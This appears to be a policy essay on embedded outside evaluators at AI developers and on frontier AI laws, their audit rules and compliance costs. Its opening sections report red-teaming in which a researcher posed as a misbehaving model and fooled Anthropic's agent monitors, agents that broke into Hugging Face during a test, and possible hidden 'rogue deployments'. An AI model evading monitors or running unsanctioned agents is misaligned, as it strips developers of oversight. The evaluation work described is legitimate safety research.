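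Release checks miss some dangers, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, and its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, shows how its approach changed. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

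At Anthropic, the METR researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the same attack would have been very difficult for the models of the time, which did their hard reasoning in writing.

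METR also reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR considers regular reviews of a whole company much more promising than tests of one model at its release, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

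The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise this approach publicly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he also called for embedded evaluators at the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he too supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

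Anthropic had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed it promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made commitments under the same accord. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, requires less than Altman offered, since a company can work with an auditor without giving it the same access as an employee.

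### What the companies agreed

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, which will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

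OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of METR and Accenture at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time | Unclear | 6 |
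| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Investment planned over five years | Four months |
| Access | Internal research data, a private risk report, about 15 interviews | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Both companies invest | Unclear |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, any non-public information | Unclear | OpenAI may request it for confidential information |
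| What gets published | An assessment and a companion review | Unclear | Two reports |

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

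METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have a preliminary agreement for a second project, on OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it does seem closer to that than to independent inspection.

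### Altman's pledge and the approved list

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

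Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that staff switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap. Otherwise it would ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it discourages employees from raising problems their managers would like to keep quiet.

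OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The narrow access may be temporary, but OpenAI gets much of the reputational benefit as soon as it announces a programme, so it has less reason to widen access later.

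### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week study inside the company. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any increase came from AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than people can check the results.

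Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main calculation. METR used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. It found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on roughly double but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its conclusion covers well-specified tasks of the kind a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

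METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

The private data also let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that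 one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but much less informative than "about two" would have been.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public document could not have judged this with any confidence, so giving an outside evaluator access was useful in this case.

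### What rivals and the public can learn

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing their contents. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts.

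Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they would an ordinary scientific paper. The published analyses alone allow for an acceleration as low as 1.1, which is almost none. METR is more confident partly because of evidence it cannot show. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the whole report, which would help legislators but not scientists.

Rivals learn from the public version that AI assistance probably explains most of Anthropic's acceleration and that extra computing power for training does not. They don't learn which parts of the research AI speeds up most. That detail is worth more to a small developer than to a large one, because a large developer can find it out by trying several approaches at once, while a small one has computing power for only one or two.

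Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is good if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same pages, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions how much each motive contributed.

Evidence about safety measures should be easier to publish than evidence about training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under less favourable terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, which relied only on the company's internal risk report and so probably contained fewer commercial secrets than the November assessment.

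In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents because it is legally and socially hard for them to exchange detailed information in private. Researchers at these companies do read each other's papers and risk reports, but these are seldom detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. To copy a monitoring method, an engineer needs to know what the monitor reads, what it looks for, and how often it is wrong.

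Evaluators also carry knowledge between companies without publishing it. METR can't reveal Anthropic's secrets to OpenAI, but after finding weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, its staff presumably knew what kinds of weakness to look for at OpenAI by October. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, this counts as a leak that raises β, but only among the companies METR visits. Other developers have to rely on the published reports.

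### Whether developers act on the findings

An evaluation improves oversight only if the developer acts on its findings. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, compared evaluators' findings with developers' public responses. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

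The researchers then picked out 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of them (86%). Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

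The 86% probably overstates how often developers did nothing. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Developers may fix many faults quietly, because announcing a repair draws attention to the fault. But other developers can't learn from repairs they don't hear about, and customers can't tell whether a fault was fixed or ignored.

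METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer openly without losing access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to, among other things, the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Three months later, Anthropic let a METR team in for the longer study. In the published result, METR still found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

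### Who gets an evaluator

METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff. The Anthropic assessment used about 28 weeks of one person's work, and Apollo's project at OpenAI should take about 104 weeks. If METR's 25 people spent half their time on assessments and took no holidays, they could complete about 23 a year the size of the Anthropic study, or six the size of Apollo's. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and giving each of them one assessment like Apollo's every year would take 24 full-time people.

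Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. If an evaluator's researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the Anthropic assessment cost about $270,000 in staff time, or 0.05% of revenue for the hypothetical developer with $500 million and 0.5% for the one with $50 million. On the same assumption, Apollo's project would cost about $1 million, or 2% of the smaller developer's revenue, the same as the hypothetical vendor's annual monitoring fee. The developer's own staff would also have to find records and answer questions, which is harder for a company whose few engineers are all busy with the next model.

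So far the evaluators have mostly worked with large companies. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This makes sense because METR studies whether people could lose control of the most advanced systems, and these companies build most of them. But METR's donors are therefore paying to find weaknesses in the monitoring systems of some of the richest companies in the world, while small developers get only what METR can publish afterwards.

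Embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't harm competition as long as nobody expects small developers to have them too. It would become a problem if a large customer or a law required an embedded evaluator before evaluators had time to work with every developer. Small developers would then have to wait, while companies with existing agreements would already meet the requirement.

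New money may ease the shortage. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's and Accenture's plans total at least $400 million a year. Accenture could eventually offer its new skills to other developers, much as auditors serve many clients. In the meantime, it may hire people away from smaller evaluators, and it will have learned the job on Anthropic's systems and with Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic's half averages $200 million a year, which would be 0.7% of revenue for the $30 billion developer in the invented example and 40% for the $500 million one.

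New evaluators also face fixed costs, particularly for security. No sensible developer will show its unreleased models to an organisation that is easy to break into. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, others searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. A new evaluator with five staff would need much the same protection.

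Published tools spread some of this capacity. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach includes a methods appendix, although Cotra acknowledges that METR did not share its prompts or code. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to withhold test questions, because a developer could train its model on the answers. A small developer can therefore copy the general method but still has to write many of its own tests.

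Government institutes test some models at taxpayers' expense. In 2026 the British institute and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together, and the British institute later tested K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese company that no embedded evaluator had visited got a detailed public assessment. The institutes also share methods, and their 2024 report on Claude included the instructions the American team gave its automated grader. But they concentrate on abilities that worry governments, such as hacking and biology, so a developer with an ordinary customer-service model would probably wait a long time to have it tested.

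### Who pays the evaluator

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets these criteria better than most evaluators. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It is funded mainly by foundations and wealthy individuals, along with the British institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it studies, both for evaluations and for its own research.

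METR also needs the companies' permission, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back and choose another evaluator. This creates a temptation to go easy on a host. Anthropic's friendly reaction to the May criticism is reassuring, but one such reaction does not remove the temptation, which is probably stronger for a commercial evaluator that needs the next contract.

Accenture's position is harder to judge. It is investing its own money and has many other clients, so it may not depend heavily on Anthropic. But it also sells help with adopting AI, and a finding that frightened businesses away from AI would hurt those sales. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable independently. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it is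 still awkward for an inspector to have a client that considered buying it.

American banks also choose and pay the independent testers of their compliance programmes. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose three evaluators would approve a particular developer's safety measures with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%. If the developer knows this, it will hire the third and have a 90% chance of passing. If somebody else picked the evaluator at random, the developer's chance would be 60%. The strict evaluator would also keep getting work, whereas it might have to relax its standards or close if developers chose for themselves.

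Random assignment would also help small developers by giving them the same chance as OpenAI of getting the best team. It would work badly at first, though, because some questions may have only one or two suitable evaluators. SecureBio's knowledge of pathogens, for example, does not qualify it to examine a training run. Developers would also have to open their systems to a team they had not chosen, and a leak could benefit a rival.

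A pooled fund would keep evaluators from being paid directly by the companies they inspect. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would collect $15 million a year from a developer with $30 billion, $250,000 from one with $500 million, and $25,000 from one with $50 million. At $270,000 for each basic assessment, the middle developer's levy would roughly cover its own assessment, and the largest developer's would pay for everyone else's. Large developers might accept this to earn public trust, but they would also expect a say in how the fund spent their money. Anthropic says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

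Licensing could exclude evaluators with weak security or no relevant expertise. It would also favour firms like Accenture that already have compliance departments, and a costly licence would make the shortage worse. Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence and reasoning as they can, so that other scientists can recognise the careless or overly friendly ones. That costs less than a licensing body, but Anthropic's redactions show how little evidence may be left to publish when the subject is commercially sensitive.

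The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, doubts that any of these systems will work without careful design. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests that measure what they are supposed to are still very difficult to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An official certificate could make an unreliable test look authoritative. Cotra similarly thinks it is premature to talk about embedded evaluators "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

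CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Casper and his co-authors would formally require developers to respond to audit findings and someone to check the repairs. Without such requirements, an audit is mainly a fixed cost. A $270,000 audit that changed nothing would cost the developer with $50 million in revenue 0.5% of that revenue, and the one with $30 billion about 0.001%.

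## Frontier AI laws that exempt small developers

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It is the first state to require such audits and the third, after California and New York, to set safety and reporting duties for large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three states exempt small companies from most of their requirements. The European Union regulates similar models but has no exemption based on low revenue.

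### Who the four laws cover

Under the three state laws, a company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table also includes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Law or proposal | Training operations | Size test for the full duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside review | Start |
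|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | 15 days | Not required | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Annual audit | 2027 for fees, 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | None | 2 to 10 days for the gravest | Outside testing under a voluntary code, with exceptions | 2 August 2025 |
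| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | 15 days | Regular independent evaluation | Evaluation within six months of enactment |

California's duties took effect first, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and normally update the state every three months on risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no quality standard for the framework, risk assessments or updates.

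Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under California's SB 53. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), they must publish a short report with each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither California nor New York aimed its law at small developers, which is right in practice.

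Most start-ups don't meet even the first test, which is based on the computing power a developer itself uses to train a model. A company that adapts somebody else's model is therefore normally outside California's law. The revenue test can produce odd results. A retailer with $2 billion in sales and no AI income would count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model, but an independent laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would not.

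New York originally defined large developers by their computing, which could have covered that laboratory. It switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, which left them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the cost of compliance may rise without a new law.

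Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common model emerging. The second description is closer to what a compliance department would experience. The definitions match almost word for word, so one safety framework can serve all three states. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet all three deadlines, though each state allows only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

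### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the developer published what it had to, followed its own framework and has adequate internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass if it follows that framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

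The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, which few organisations have done.

A newly covered company will have little time to find an auditor. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and needs a published framework that day. It must retain an auditor starting 90 days later, on 1 April. The company can start looking before it crosses the threshold, but so can other developers that need an auditor.

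If Congress passes an equivalent law that includes independent audits, Illinois lets developers avoid duplicate work by complying with the federal law instead. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reports.

### The EU rules

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities". The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European policy institute interface (2025) describes these as the world's first binding requirements of their kind. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of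 Practice*.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. It allows them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter much more demanding than current industry practice.

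The EU exempts free open-source models without systemic risk from most of the documentation requirements, and the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. But a start-up with no revenue that trains a model above 10²⁵ operations has the same basic duties as Google. A training run of that size would cost about $10 million at the 2023 prices behind the $100 million estimate for 10²⁶ operations, and the cost falls as chips improve. The EU threshold therefore covers more small companies every year unless regulators raise it, which the revenue test prevents in the three states.

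### Anthropic's proposal

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) is written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that exceed 10²⁵ training operations and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. The retailer in the earlier example would be exempt unless it spent heavily on AI, and the laboratory with no sales would be covered once its research spending passed $1 billion a year.

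The duties are also heavier than those in any of the three states. Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they had followed their safety framework, and maintain security against outside attackers and disloyal employees. At least one independent evaluator would review their risk reports and publish its conclusions.

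Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter unsafe models, and lists several options without choosing one. An agency might fine a developer, or stop it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation. In extreme cases, the agency might restrict models already in use. Lawmakers could limit this power by requiring the agency to go to court or by letting it act only on a fixed list of violations.

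### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies get a regulator or legislature to serve their interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

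In July 2026 Provos made the accusation in more detail, arguing that Anthropic's framework would let a start-up experiment below the threshold but regulate it just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders. The $1 billion spending test can apply to a laboratory before it has earned anything. Anthropic already employs the safety staff and lawyers and publishes the reports that its framework would require, so in Provos's view the law would make an expense Anthropic chose a condition of entry for everyone else. Evaluators, law firms and compliance vendors would profit too.

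Provos also expects the threshold to cover more developers over time. Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually want to use a model's capabilities as the test, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether the financial tests would stay. If they didn't, the law would cover a small company with a capable model. In SB 53, California's legislature also said that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

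Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered Sacks a week after the accusation in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no business sense.

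The argument about customers is a better reply to Sacks than to Provos. Anthropic profits from start-ups that build products on Claude but not from those that train competing models, and Provos is concerned with the latter.

The history of SB 53 is some evidence that Anthropic did not support the bill to burden small rivals. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter after the bill had been amended. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would have preferred the earlier version. But few companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million were likely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic gave up little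 by accepting the higher threshold.

Anthropic also influenced the Illinois law. Amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how proprietary information is protected, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Every developer facing an audit has reason to want such clarity, so the amendments are stronger evidence that Anthropic had access to lawmakers than that it tried to exclude anyone.

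Sacks may also have been thinking of broader state laws. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines California's official estimates for new privacy rules that could apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses. Adapting software to the rules on automated decisions would cost each business up to about $33,000 in the first year, and a risk assessment would cost about $6,800, or $17,800 if the business hired consultants. These rules affect companies with revenue far below $500 million. But they amend a 2018 privacy law, and Sacks gave no evidence in his short post that Anthropic was responsible for them.

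### What a newly covered developer would pay

Published estimates are a poor guide to what it costs developers to comply with the frontier laws. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own expenses, such as contract workers to plan a public computing cluster. European estimates mostly concern "high-risk systems", such as software for hiring or credit decisions, which fall under separate rules in the AI Act. Germany's statistics office put the compliance cost for such a system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, but that estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

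Two other estimates are closer to these duties. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that five people would need three months to make one general-purpose model comply with a draft of the EU rules. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of the 15 companies it thought the rule might cover. Trade groups considered this estimate far too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

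The next table uses these figures to estimate what the three state laws would cost a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue. It assumes two new models a year and $500,000 per employee, including overheads.

| Duty | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | Five people for three months per model | $1.25 million |
| Quarterly summaries and incident reports | The executive's highest figure | $0.82 million |
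| Following the law in three states | Two full-time staff | $1 million |
| Illinois audit | As large as Apollo's project at OpenAI | $1 million |
| Fees in New York and Illinois | Each state spends $5 million, split equally among ten developers | $1 million |
| Total | | $5.07 million |

The total is about 1% of revenue for the new entrant and 0.02% for a developer with $30 billion in revenue. That gap is probably too small to stop a company that can pay for frontier training. Even if every figure in the table is three times too low, the new entrant pays about 3%. Rinehart gives some reason to allow for an error that large. When he asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year work required by the federal reporting rule, their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but the official figure may not be much more reliable.

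How the states divide their fees will matter more to the new entrant than to the leaders. New York and Illinois both charge each large developer a "pro rata" share of the state's costs, but neither text defines the phrase. If the states divided $10 million equally, the new entrant would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. If they divided it by revenue, and covered developers earned a combined $200 billion, the entrant would pay $25,000.

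Penalties have the same weakness. A maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is 0.6% of the new entrant's revenue and 0.01% of the largest developer's. The largest developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a release. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue. This would cost Anthropic more than a fixed maximum, which is evidence that the company did not design every part of the framework to burden smaller rivals.

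The framework's other duties would cost more than those in the state laws, because they include testing and security. If they required everything that the $30 million core team provides in the earlier invented example, they would cost a laboratory with no revenue and a $1 billion annual research budget 3% of that budget. Provos is right that the spending test can apply to a company before it earns anything, but the company would have to be one of the best-funded start-ups in the world. Some of the $30 million would also pay for work that customers or investors expect anyway, so the law itself would add less than that to the company's costs.

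A blocked release could be far more expensive. Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could block a developer's further releases if an independent evaluation was missing or the evaluator had too little time. A new laboratory might fail either requirement because evaluators are scarce. During a two-month wait, it would spend about $167 million of its $1 billion budget. Much of that would still pay for useful research, but competitors that already had an evaluator would be selling newer models.

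This danger is the best argument for Provos's side, but it depends on details that lawmakers can change. They could postpone the evaluation requirement for a new entrant that could not find an evaluator despite looking, or have a government institute do the evaluation. Anthropic itself proposes building government evaluation capacity and assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

### Companies that stayed small to avoid audits

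A threshold can also hold companies back before they reach it. The best-studied example is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's managers to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate and an outside auditor to check their assessment. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million began to comply in late 2004. Smaller companies got repeated extensions, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside auditor's check.

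In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million. Those that had to comply paid roughly twice as much in audit fees. They also reported their earnings more cautiously, which was one of the law's aims, but on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

Some companies acted to stay below the threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that exempt companies invested less than comparable ones and paid more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these can keep public float down. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) later found unusually many companies just below several such thresholds, and estimated from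 this that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value. But these costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

AI developers have a weaker incentive to stay small than companies facing section 404 audits. At a 10% discount rate, an audit that cost a company an extra $700,000 a year forever would be equivalent to losing $7 million today, or about 9% of a $75 million float. The $5.07 million a year in the table is equivalent to losing about $51 million today. That is about 1% of the value of an AI developer with $500 million in revenue that investors value at ten times revenue.

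Revenue is also harder to hold down than public float. A listed company can reduce its float by buying back shares, but an AI developer would have to refuse sales or delay contracts to keep revenue down. The developer could more easily stay below the computing threshold. If it planned a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, it might stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶ and lose very little performance. The state laws make this somewhat harder by also counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An unusual number of models just below 10²⁶ would be an early sign that developers were avoiding the laws.

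### What happened under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has no general exemption for small companies. It covers nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including hobbyists who publish apps.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. These vendors supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many collect personal data. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most relative to others.

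By the end of 2018 both overall changes had disappeared, although the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have dropped small vendors because they feared fines, and brought them back when few fines came. If so, entrenchment depends on both what a law requires and how strictly regulators enforce it, and a study done a few weeks after a new AI law takes effect could badly overstate the damage to competition.

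App developers did not recover in the same way. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that, in addition to the exit of about a third of the apps mentioned earlier, the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. Using an economic model, they estimate that app use and the benefit to consumers both fell by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so some of those that never appeared would have been successes.

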